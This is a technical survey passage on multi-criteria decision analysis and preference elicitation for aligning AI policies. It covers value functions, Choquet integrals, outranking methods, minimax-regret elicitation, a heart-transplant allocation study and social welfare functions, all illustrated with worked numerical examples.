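Suppose for simplicity that Noor's marginals are straight lines, so the value of a policy is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × warmth. She is sure of two comparisons between policies she has used before. She prefers a policy scoring (6, 6) to one scoring (9, 2), which requires 6 > 2 + 7w, so w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. She also prefers (7, 3) to (4, 5), which requires 3 + 4w > 5 − w, so w is above 0.4. The table shows the values of four new candidates at both ends of this range.

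| Policy | Accuracy | Warmth | Value at w = 0.40 | Value at w = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| L | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| M | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| N | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Values change linearly with w, so a policy that is better than another at both ends of the range is better throughout. L is necessarily better than K and N, and M is necessarily better than K. In each of the other three pairs, the order changes within the range, so each policy is possibly better than the other. The two judgements therefore rank three of the six pairs, while dominance alone ranks none.

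With more criteria, a linear programme replaces the table. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) uses a simple version that finds the largest value of U(a) − U(b) over all compatible functions. If this maximum is negative, b is necessarily better. For K and M, the difference is 4w − 3, which is at most −0.71, so M is necessarily better.

The partial ranking also shows that the next question for Noor is whether she prefers L or M, the only policies that no other policy necessarily beats. If she prefers M, w must exceed 0.5, and M then beats all three rivals under every remaining weight. The order of K and N is still undetermined, but she doesn't need it to choose.

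Analysts sometimes sample compatible functions at random and report how often each option wins. Before Noor's third answer, M beats L for 42% of the weights between 0.4 and 0.57. That figure depends on treating all compatible weights as equally likely, which nothing in her answers supports.

These conclusions are robust only within the chosen family of functions. If Noor's marginals can take any increasing shape, her first two judgements no longer determine the order of any of the six pairs. For example, K beats L if she cares a lot about whether accuracy exceeds 5 and very little about warmth above 3. An analyst who assumes the marginals are straight lines gets a fuller ranking from the same answers, but part of that ranking comes from the assumption.

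Sometimes no additive function reproduces all of a person's judgements. The analyst can then accept a small error, use a model that lets criteria interact, or identify the conflicting judgements with an integer programme and ask the person to revise some of them.

### Interacting criteria and the Choquet integral

In an additive model, the importance of two criteria together is the sum of their separate importances. The Choquet integral drops this restriction by using a capacity, a function v that assigns an importance to every set of criteria. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the empty set has capacity 0, the full set has capacity 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its capacity.

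To compute the integral, sort an option's scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and set x₍₀₎ = 0. Then

C(x) = Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · v(Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the set of criteria with a score of at least x₍ᵢ₎. Suppose accuracy and warmth each have a capacity of 0.3 alone and 1 together. A policy with scores of (8, 2) reaches 2 on both criteria, which contributes 2 × 1. Only accuracy continues for another 6 points, which contributes 6 × 0.3. The total is 3.8. A policy with (5, 5) scores 5, although equal weights would tie the two policies.

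The two separate capacities add up to less than 1, so the criteria complement each other and balanced policies score well. If each capacity were 0.7, the criteria would be partial substitutes, and (8, 2) would score 6.2. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both patterns with computers. Computers with many processor cores usually have a high processor speed too, so the two together should add less than the sum of their separate values. High speed usually comes at a high price, so a computer that is both fast and cheap should get a bonus.

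The integral reduces to the plain average when each criterion alone has a capacity of 0.5, to the lower score when each has a capacity of 0, and to the higher score when each has a capacity of 1. With capacities of 0.3, it gives the higher score a weight of 0.3 and the lower score a weight of 0.7, whichever criterion is which. Welfare economists apply the same formula to people instead of criteria and call it generalised Gini welfare.

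*Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) explains that fitting a capacity to judgements again leads to linear conditions. For example, the score of (8, 2) is 2 + 6v(accuracy), so anyone who prefers (5, 5) must have v(accuracy) below 0.5. The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of criteria. Ten criteria leave 1,022 capacity values to determine, or 54 free parameters if only pairs can interact. Gilbert and colleagues add only the interactions needed to reproduce the judgements. In one of their examples, they reproduce a ranking with five parameters, one for each of four features and a large penalty for one set of three, whereas the full model with interactions among up to three features would need 14.

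A more basic difficulty is that the integral compares scores across criteria, so an 8 for accuracy must mean the same as an 8 for warmth. Suppose the developer adds four points to every warmth score, so that (8, 2) becomes (8, 6) and (5, 5) becomes (5, 9). A weighted average still ranks the policies in the same order, but the Choquet integral now scores them 6.6 and 6.2, which reverses their order. Timonin objects that analysts routinely assume a common scale after a simple normalisation, with little justification. Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption by using an additive function with a bonus or penalty for particular pairs of criteria. Their approach seems safer for a chatbot, where accuracy might come from a test set and warmth from user ratings.

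### Outranking relations and vetoes

A value function ranks every pair of options, and an additive one lets a large enough gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. Noor might instead think that two very different policies are not comparable, or that no amount of warmth could make up for much worse accuracy. Outranking methods, such as the ELECTRE family that Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, can represent both views.

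Option a outranks option b if there is enough support for the statement that a is at least as good as b, and no strong objection to it. The concordance index measures the support:

C(a, b) = w₁·c₁(a, b) + … + wₙ·cₙ(a, b), with weights that sum to 1.

The term cᵢ is 1 unless a is behind b on criterion i by more than an indifference threshold. It is 0 if a is behind by at least a larger preference threshold, and it falls steadily between the two. For a to outrank b, the concordance index must reach a cutting level λ, usually between 0.5 and 1. Each criterion also has a veto threshold. If b leads by at least that much on any criterion, a does not outrank b, however high the index is. The weights act as voting power, and increasing a's lead on a criterion does not raise the index.

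Consider three policies with a third criterion, speed. The criteria have equal weights, λ is 0.6, and the indifference and preference thresholds are zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Warmth | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Z | 3 | 9 | 6 |

X beats Y on accuracy and warmth, so its concordance is 2/3 and it outranks Y. In the same way, Y outranks Z because it beats Z on accuracy and speed, and Z outranks X because it beats X on warmth and speed. The three results form a cycle because a different pair of criteria decides each comparison, just as majority voting can produce a cycle when a different majority decides each comparison.

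The usual way to choose from an outranking relation is to look for a kernel, but this cycle has none. A kernel is a set of options in which no option outranks another and at least one outranks each option outside the set.

A veto threshold of 6 on every criterion would break the cycle, because X trails Y by 6 points on speed, Y trails Z by 6 on warmth and Z trails X by 6 on accuracy. Each veto removes one link, so no policy outranks any other and all three are incomparable. This may be useful to Noor as a sign that choosing among these policies needs more thought.

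A fixed veto threshold also makes the result jump when a score changes slightly. ELECTRE III softens the veto, as *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) describes. Each criterion has a discordance d, between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly it opposes the outranking. If d exceeds the concordance C, the credibility of the outranking falls to C × (1 − d)/(1 − C). With C = 0.8 and d = 0.9, the credibility is 0.4, which is below the usual cutting levels.

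All these thresholds need values. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) counts up to 4np − 3n + 1 parameters in ELECTRE TRI, a method that sorts options on n criteria into p ordered categories. Five criteria and four categories can require 66 parameters. These parameters also interact, since a veto can cancel the effect of a strong coalition of criteria. Robust ordinal regression can infer them from examples, as it does for value functions, but the optimisation problem then needs yes-or-no variables, because an outranking can fail through either low concordance or a veto.

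### Constructing preferences and learning them from data

RLHF belongs to a separate tradition that computer scientists call preference learning. Hüllermeier and Słowiński compare it with decision aiding in detail.

| | Multi-criteria decision aiding | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | One person or an identified group | A population |
| Data | A few judgements, limited by fatigue | Large data sets with noisy labels |
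| Inconsistent answers | The person corrects them, or the model represents them explicitly | Random error in the data |
| The person's role | Takes part throughout | Often only supplies labels |
| Test of success | The person accepts the recommendation | Accurate predictions on new data |

The two traditions also differ on what a preference is. Preference learning normally assumes that an unknown process generated the data and tries to predict its future output. Decision aiding in the tradition Roy founded assumes that people facing a new problem do not yet have complete preferences, and that the analyst's questions help to form them. Noor, for example, may not have considered whether she prefers M to L until the partial ranking made the question important.

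Hüllermeier and Słowiński argue that an experimental comparison of the two traditions' results would not be meaningful, because there is no prior truth to recover and no way to measure how much the person has learned. This is a good reason not to rank them by predictive accuracy alone. The same problem makes decision aiding hard to evaluate, since a person might accept a recommendation because they are tired or trust the software too much. Researchers could still test whether people stand by their choices a month later, or make the same choice when the questions come in a different order.

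Some methods combine the traditions. An analyst can treat the value U from a multi-criteria model as hidden and assume that the person says yes to an option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γ(U − β))), where β is the person's threshold and γ measures how consistently they answer. Replacing β with the value of a competing option and setting γ to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer could therefore fit an additive function or a Choquet integral where RLHF uses a neural network. If the marginals are non-decreasing, improving an option on any criterion could never lower the predicted preference for it, which an ordinary neural reward model does not guarantee. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses Choquet integrals in an image classifier to combine recognisable concepts into a prediction.

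### Accuracy with few examples

Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models learn from small samples in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*. One method was UTADIS, a version of UTA that sorts options into ordered categories by comparing each option's value with cut-off points. UTADIS minimises the total amount by which the examples miss their categories. They compared it with a version that squares these shortfalls and with a proportional-odds model, which fits the same additive function by maximising the probability of the observed categories. They also tested two general machine-learning methods that do not use a value function.

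One data set contained the five published scores of each of 1,004 universities in the QS World University Rankings for 2026, with the universities grouped into four categories by rank. Another, ESL, contained 488 alternatives that people had judged on four criteria and sorted into nine categories. The researchers drew 100 random samples of each size and measured accuracy on the remaining cases.

| Method | QS, 20 examples | QS, 320 examples | ESL, 50 examples | ESL, 200 examples |
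|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTADIS | 81.2% | 97.7% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| UTADIS with squared shortfalls | 83.6% | 98.4% | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| Proportional odds, additive value | 84.5% | 98.2% | 64.9% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 70.7% | 94.2% | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| Random forest | 67.2% | 87.9% | 56.4% | 63.6% |

The lead of more than ten points with 20 university examples exaggerates the advantage of additive models, because QS calculates its ranking as a weighted sum, the kind of rule these models fit. On ESL the lead is smaller, but it persists at 200 examples. On three other sets of human judgements, the best method reached only 26%, 61% and 57% with 200 examples, compared with 18%, 40% and 40% from always guessing the most common category. These methods could not predict many of the decisions in those sets from the recorded criteria.

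Part of the gain from squaring seems to come from the choice among compatible functions. Basic UTADIS returns a function at a corner of the compatible set. Using the function at the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the set also gave 83.6% accuracy on 20 university examples. Squaring reduced accuracy when labels were badly wrong. In simulations where 10% of the options had a label at least two categories from the truth, UTADIS reached 89.3% with 160 examples and the squared version 80.1%.

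The additive models also depend on knowing the direction of each criterion. In a simulation where the best score on one criterion lay in the middle of its scale, the support vector machine reached 80.8% with 160 examples, and the squared version of UTADIS reached 70.3%. Warmth could easily be such a criterion, since a chatbot can be too warm. None of the study's examples came from a real decision maker working with an analyst, so the study does not test the setting decision aiding was designed for.

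### Long-run and uncertain outcomes

A policy's score on a criterion summarises many uncertain outcomes, unlike the fixed scores of universities and computers. The analyst must therefore decide whether to apply the value function before or after averaging those outcomes.

Suppose one policy scores (8, 2) in half of its conversations and (2, 8) in the other half. With the capacity from earlier, every conversation has a Choquet value of 3.8, so the average value is also 3.8. But the average scores are (5, 5), which have a Choquet value of 5. Noor has to say whether she wants accuracy and warmth together in each conversation or only on balance across all of them.

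Her answer also determines whether ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise for the goal. If balance matters within each conversation, the developer can use the conversation's Choquet value as its reward. If balance matters only on average, no reward for individual conversations can represent the goal, as with the campaign letters. Using the Choquet value as the reward would value the even mixture at 3.8, the same as always scoring (8, 2) or always scoring (2, 8), instead of 5.

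Averages also hide risk. A policy that scores 7 for accuracy in every conversation has the same average as one that scores 10 in 70% of conversations and 0 in the rest. Hüllermeier and Słowiński mention a version of robust ordinal regression for risky decisions that treats quantiles of gain or loss as separate criteria. Noor could then consider both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst 5% of conversations, which is 7 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

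Researchers have tested few of these models on learned policies with long-run, uncertain outcomes. Both the scores and the judgements would be less reliable for such policies than in the university data. The developer has to estimate each score from a sample of conversations, and a small error can move a policy across a veto threshold. Noor would be comparing rows of numbers that summarise months of conversations she has not seen.

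## Eliciting trade-offs over what a policy achieves

Noor may find it hard to compare whole policies, but a developer who trains one for her needs her to do so. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to make such comparisons for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average of the inferred preferences. Their method builds on earlier work about which questions to ask and when to stop asking.

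### How each answer narrows the weights

Suppose Noor values a policy by a weighted sum of its scores, using non-negative weights w that sum to 1. She prefers policy x to policy y when w · (x − y) > 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If she says she prefers x, her answer rules out all the weights on the other side.

Take two policies scored on accuracy, warmth and speed, with x = (8, 4, 5) and y = (5, 6, 6). The difference is (3, −2, −1), so if Noor chooses x, then

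3w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ > 0.

Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give 0.7 and remain possible, while weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give −0.7 and are ruled out. The possible weights form a triangle, and the boundary runs through its centre, where all three weights are equal. Choosing x leaves 45% of the triangle, and choosing y leaves 55%. If Noor finds the two policies about equally good, only a thin strip along the boundary remains.

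A cutting-plane method repeats this step. It finds a central point of the remaining weights and constructs two options that would tie there, so either answer removes a large share of them. The version in the heart study also makes the options differ in the direction where the remaining weights are most spread out.

Ignoring constant factors, finding six weights to within 0.05 takes at least 14 questions with three possible answers each. There are about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possibilities to tell apart, and 13 questions can distinguish at most 3¹³, or 1.6 million. This calculation assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility can be any increasing function of the objectives, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

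### Minimax regret and when to stop

A developer can often choose a good policy long before the weights are known precisely. After Noor's first two answers about policies K, L, M and N, her weight on accuracy lay between 0.40 and 0.57. L was the best policy at the lower end, 0.4 points ahead of M, and M was the best at the upper end, 0.3 points ahead of L. Choosing L loses her at most 0.3 points, wherever her weight lies in that range. The largest possible losses from M, N and K are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8, so L is the minimax-regret choice. If Noor wouldn't mind losing 0.3 points, she doesn't need to answer any more questions.

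Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea when the reward for every state-action pair is uncertain. In terms of occupancy measures, they look for the policy d that achieves

min over d of max over R of [max over d′ of R · d′ − R · d],

where R ranges over all reward functions consistent with the answers so far. The bracket is the regret, the return that d loses compared with the best policy for R. If the result is 0.3, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.3 under any reward function that is still possible.

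They ask questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", which an analyst can rephrase as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. To pick the next question, they multiply the remaining uncertainty about each reward by how often the current policy, or the strongest competing policy, visits that state-action pair. A reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the regret, so they have no reason to ask about it.

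In 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length at that point. In a larger example about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

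The simulated users in these experiments never made mistakes. A single wrong answer can permanently rule out a person's true weights, and later answers may then rule out all the others. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) avoids this by fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. A mistake then shifts the estimate without ruling out any weights, but the developer loses the guarantee about the worst possible loss.

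### Asking about outcomes or decisions

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, argue for comparing whole policies. A single step of a car journey means little to a passenger, and a single journey does not show how risky a policy is. If one policy produces good and bad journeys at random and another always produces mediocre ones, comparing individual journeys does not reveal which policy the passenger prefers.

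Their solution is to describe each policy by a few example histories with weights attached. With k objectives, k + 1 examples are always enough to reproduce the policy's return vector exactly. For example, driving to the airport might take 40 minutes on 90% of days and three hours on the rest, while the subway always takes an hour. Noor has three criteria, so four weighted conversations would be enough, and she could read them. They would match the policy's averages on those criteria only, so they could still mislead her about anything else, such as how often the policy gives dangerous advice.

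A weighted sum of averages still doesn't account for risk. Driving takes only 54 minutes on average, but someone might take the subway to be sure of catching a flight.

US organ allocation has relied on questions about individual priorities. The current rule for adult hearts sorts candidates into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood match and distance from the donor, then orders each tier by waiting time. The US now ranks lung candidates by a weighted score and is considering the same approach for hearts. Officials set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more in ranking a candidate if all else is equal.

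Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. If someone wants donated hearts to add as many years of life as possible, the priority an urgent patient should get depends on how long the other patients can wait and which hearts will arrive next week. Survey participants have to guess these factors, which a computer can estimate from records. Regan and Boutilier make the similar point that people asked about rewards may call a state good only because it leads to other good states.

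### The heart transplant study

In the heart study, participants therefore compared entire allocation systems on six objectives, which the researchers chose with help from clinical experts. In one question, system B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart and system A gained 9.7. Of the patients who received no transplant, 67.4% survived their first year on the waiting list under B and 53.5% under A. But B gave transplants to only 57.2% of patients from deprived areas, compared with 62.6% under A. The systems differed less on the other three objectives. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call", and could explain their answer in writing.

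The researchers scaled each objective from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For example, life years ran from 5 to 22 and distance from 1,000 miles down to 0. They then found each person's weights in two phases.

The first phase used up to 30 cutting-plane questions. This method works well at the start but can stall when the remaining set of weights is small. The second phase, called sieving, started from millions of hypothetical systems, each with scaled scores that form a vector of length 1. A person's favourite among these systems has scores proportional to their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The program drew a small random sample and had the participant sort it through pairwise comparisons. It then discarded every system that, given the answers, had to be worse than the current favourite, and repeated the process. In theory, each round removes at least half of the remaining systems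 on average, which limits the expected number of questions.

The 26 participants who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten random questions as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when predictions that contradicted the participant by no more than 0.1 in utility also counted as correct.

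That tolerance is wide. With the average weights, system B in the question above leads by about 0.08, so either choice would count as a correct prediction. The exact figure better reflects how well the model predicts people's choices.

The researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. They first used an optimisation program to find the best allocation for January to March 2019, given all the donors and patients who would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without information about future arrivals. The table compares the network's policy with others in a simulation of April to December 2019. The greedy rule gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years.

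| Objective | Mean weight | Current rule | Greedy rule | Trained policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
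| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility with the mean weights | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to the hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

### Where the improvement came from

The ratios in the last row depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility would not change anyone's preferences, but it would raise the current rule's ratio from 0.66 to 0.84 and the trained policy's from 0.95 to 0.97. Comparing differences in utility avoids this problem. The trained policy closes 84% of the gap between the current rule and the hindsight optimum, and the greedy rule closes 77%.

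About nine tenths of the trained policy's gain over the current rule comes from life years, and the greedy rule achieves that part without elicited weights. The weights mainly help in the smaller step from the greedy rule to the trained policy, where transplant rates rise for both disadvantaged groups in exchange for slightly fewer life years.

One-year survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but almost no influence, because it varied by only 0.3 percentage points across the four policies, whereas participants had weighed differences as large as 14 points. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) recommends showing people only achievable outcomes, since asking about others wastes questions and may create unrealistic expectations. Zilberstein and colleagues chose hypothetical systems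 so that the weights would remain usable when medicine or the supply of donors changes. A regret guarantee for today's policies would not carry over after such changes. However, using hypothetical systems means that participants answer some questions that don't affect today's choice.

Hearts also travel further under the trained policy, at 731 miles on average compared with 610. With the mean weights, the extra 121 miles reduce utility by less than losing three months of life per donor heart would. A heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so longer journeys raise the risk of wasting it or of the transplant failing. Transplant surgeons might give distance more weight than the participants did. Distance is also partly a means, because people care about it largely for its effect on patients and costs.

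### Limits of the sample, the model and the simulation

The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates. They reported the participants' age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any were transplant patients or clinicians. The average weights therefore cannot represent the preferences of the people affected by heart allocation.

Another 22 people stopped early, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. If they left because they found the trade-offs offensive or too difficult, the study's average represents only people who were comfortable with such questions. The excluded people's answers still narrowed the range of their possible weights, so an analyst could check whether any weights consistent with those answers would change the choice of policy.

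The average can also hide disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some participants must have given this group far more weight than others did. As with Noor's weights, the results depend on the choice of scale. If the life-years range had been twice as wide, the same preferences would have given life years a weight of about 0.54 instead of 0.37. Averaging also requires choosing how to put different people's weights on a common scale.

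As a test of the linear model, three language models predicted the answers of the 13 participants who had written explanations. The language models saw those explanations and could use thresholds or other non-linear patterns. The linear model's fitted weights predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly. The best language model reached 73.1% on its own and 79.2% when it also received the fitted weights. The smaller gap is only four answers out of 130, so the test provides modest support for the linear model. The test does not show whether the remaining errors come from non-linear preferences or from participants who would have answered differently on another day.

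The policy results come from a simulator that replays historical records, which cannot show how hospitals would respond to a new rule. Survival models fitted to data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test period, estimate the years of life each transplant would add. The policies also choose patients partly by predicted life years. If the same errors affect both the choice of patients and the scoring, the simulation will overstate the gain, most of which comes from life years.

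### The case for questions about individual patients

Questions about outcomes can only capture views about the listed objectives. Two policies with the same six averages could choose very different patients. For example, one might raise the transplant rate for deprived areas by always picking the healthiest candidates there. People may also accept every number in the table but object to the reasons behind a decision, such as ranking patients by their past drinking or how much they will be able to work. Asking about patient A and patient B is a direct way to discover such views.

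A hospital must also justify its decision to the patient who did not get the heart, and an explanation based on national averages may not satisfy that patient. Questions about individual patients can help determine which facts a policy may use, and questions about outcomes can set the trade-offs among its effects.

This case supports having people compare concrete patients more than it supports the analytic hierarchy process, in which they compare criteria directly. Whether blood type matters more than distance has no clear answer unless the number of miles is known, and descriptions of two patients include that information.

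### Answers that change over time

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people answer such questions consistently, using kidney allocation as the example. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, six of the pairs were repeated with the patients and features in a new order.

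In the larger of the two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants almost never changed their minds about the easy pairs. On the controversial pairs, they gave the less common of their own answers 12–14% of the time, or about 10–18% across both studies. Participants could correct each choice before confirming it but did so less than 2% of the time, which suggests that most changes were not accidental. They were less consistent when they found a pair difficult.

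Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, confirmed the pattern with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for people with unstable answers and models than for those with stable ones.

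Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and use fewer features as the study went on, while others varied without an obvious pattern. A system should presumably follow the later answers if someone has reflected and changed their mind, but the earlier answers may be better if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers cannot distinguish these cases using choices alone, so they also need to learn why the person changed.

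These results are a problem for cutting-plane methods, which ask people to compare options that nearly tie, where their answers are least consistent. If each answer had a 10% chance of differing from a person's usual view, only 4% of people would give their usual view on all of 30 questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* likewise concludes that the value of choosing questions adaptively depends on how variable people's answers are and on the model of their preferences.

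 That 2024 paper advises researchers to assess both before they use such methods.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on noisy answers from simulated users, who misjudged differences in utility by up to 0.1. The error in the weights stayed below 0.35, but the target was 0.05. They did not repeat questions to their human participants, so it is unknown how consistent those answers were. The kidney studies did not ask about system outcomes, and it is still unclear whether people answer such questions more consistently.

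### Recovering two people's preferences from unlabelled answers

So far the analyst has known who gave each answer, but surveys and training data are often anonymous. Pooling anonymous answers can hide disagreement, because if 60% of comparisons favour one chatbot response, that figure alone doesn't show whether people disagree or answer inconsistently. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst who questions the same two people repeatedly can still recover both of their additive value functions without learning who gave which answer.

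People answer these questions with an amount instead of a choice. In one example, a long-distance traveller and a commuter consider a car that costs €30,000 and can drive 200 km on a charge. They are asked at what price a car with a 400 km range would be equally attractive. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, but it is unknown who gave which. Each question therefore allows two ways of matching answers to people, so n questions allow 2ⁿ combinations.

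The solution is to choose questions whose answers constrain each other. Suppose the analyst already knows that the traveller values the step from 100 to 200 km and the step from 200 to 300 km equally, while the commuter values the second step a quarter as much as the first. Suppose also that each person values every euro equally over the prices involved. The analyst asks both people what they would pay for each step. The answers are €2,000 and €4,000 for the first step, and €1,000 and €2,000 for the second. If the traveller had said €4,000 for the first step, they would have said €4,000 for the second too, but nobody did. So the traveller said €2,000 both times, and the commuter said €4,000 and then €1,000.

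Auriau and colleagues show how to continue in this way across every segment of every criterion with a finite number of questions. Their proof assumes exactly two people who always answer without error and whose marginal value functions are piecewise linear with known breakpoints. Ordinary RLHF data are much less informative because they contain choices instead of amounts and come from many people. Extending the method to more than two people and making it robust to error are open problems. If people were as inconsistent as the participants in the kidney studies, one changed answer could rule out every matching or make the wrong one look right.

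## Combining stakeholders' utilities with a welfare function

Even an analyst who knew every stakeholder's preferences exactly would have to recommend one policy for all of them. A social welfare function combines the stakeholders' utilities into a single number, which the developer maximises. Different functions can lead to different policies, as the returns of A, B and C illustrate.

### Four welfare functions

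Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the returns. Maximin welfare is the lowest return, so the ranking depends only on the worst-off stakeholder. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the returns, which must all be positive. Doubling one person's return then makes up for halving another's. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from the lowest, J₍₁₎, to the highest, J₍ₙ₎, and gives the lower ones more weight:

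G = w₁·J₍₁₎ + … + wₙ·J₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > … > wₙ > 0 and weights that sum to 1.

| Welfare function | A (10, 7, 1) | B (4, 4, 4) | C (3, 8, 6) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 12 | 17 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Nash product | 70 | 64 | 144 | C |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 | C |

The Gini weights set how much inequality matters. With nearly equal weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, A beats C by 5.35 to 5.30. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, B is best.

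Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this function because it has three properties they associate with fairness. Welfare rises when any return rises, and it stays the same when two stakeholders swap returns. It also rises when a better-off stakeholder transfers part of their return to a worse-off one, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them, even though the sum of returns doesn't change.

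Maximising a plain average also implies a welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that training a classifier for accuracy maximises the sum of utilities if each person gets 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. They imagine a school that uses a model to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help. Choosing students to maximise the number who pass ignores how the help is distributed and how much each student would benefit from passing.

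### Sensitivity to scale

As with Mara and Jon, the sum depends on the scale of each person's rewards. If stakeholder 3's rewards double, the sums become 19, 16 and 23, and the best policy changes from A to C. Maximin has the same weakness. If stakeholder 1's rewards double, the lowest returns become 1, 4 and 6, and C replaces B as the best policy.

The Nash product avoids this problem, because rescaling one person's rewards multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. However, its ranking depends on where each person's scale starts. Subtracting 2 from all of stakeholder 1's returns changes the products to 56, 32 and 48, so A becomes best, whereas the same subtraction would not affect the ranking by sums. In bargaining theory, zero is what a person gets if the parties don't reach an agreement. For a chatbot, the developer would have to choose a baseline to serve as zero, such as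 the policy now in use.

A common remedy is to rescale each stakeholder's returns so that their worst available policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. The sums are then 1.75 for A, 0.74 for B and 2 for C. But the result depends on which policies are being compared. Suppose there is a fourth policy with returns of 3, 4 and −9, which nobody would choose because C dominates it. Including it stretches stakeholder 3's scale, which now runs from −9 to 6, and raises A's score for that person from 0 to 0.67. A then beats C by 2.42 to 2. The next section covers methods that avoid choosing a scale by using only each stakeholder's ranking of the policies.

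### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for using a weighted sum. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each stakeholder's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

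If V₁, …, Vₙ are expected-utility functions for the stakeholders and V is one for the group, there must be constants such that

V = a₁V₁ + … + aₙVₙ + b.

By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every stakeholder the same expected utility must have the same value for the group, so V depends only on the list (V₁, …, Vₙ). When we mix two lotteries, each stakeholder's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two, weighted by the probabilities of the lotteries. The group's expected utility must average in the same way. A function that always preserves these averages is a weighted sum plus a constant.

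Positive weights require a stronger premise, strong Pareto, under which the group prefers one lottery to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Pitis uses the weaker premise so that the group can oppose the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. The weights are unique only if the stakeholders' preferences differ enough. If two people have identical utilities, the theorem determines the total weight on the pair but not how to divide it between them.

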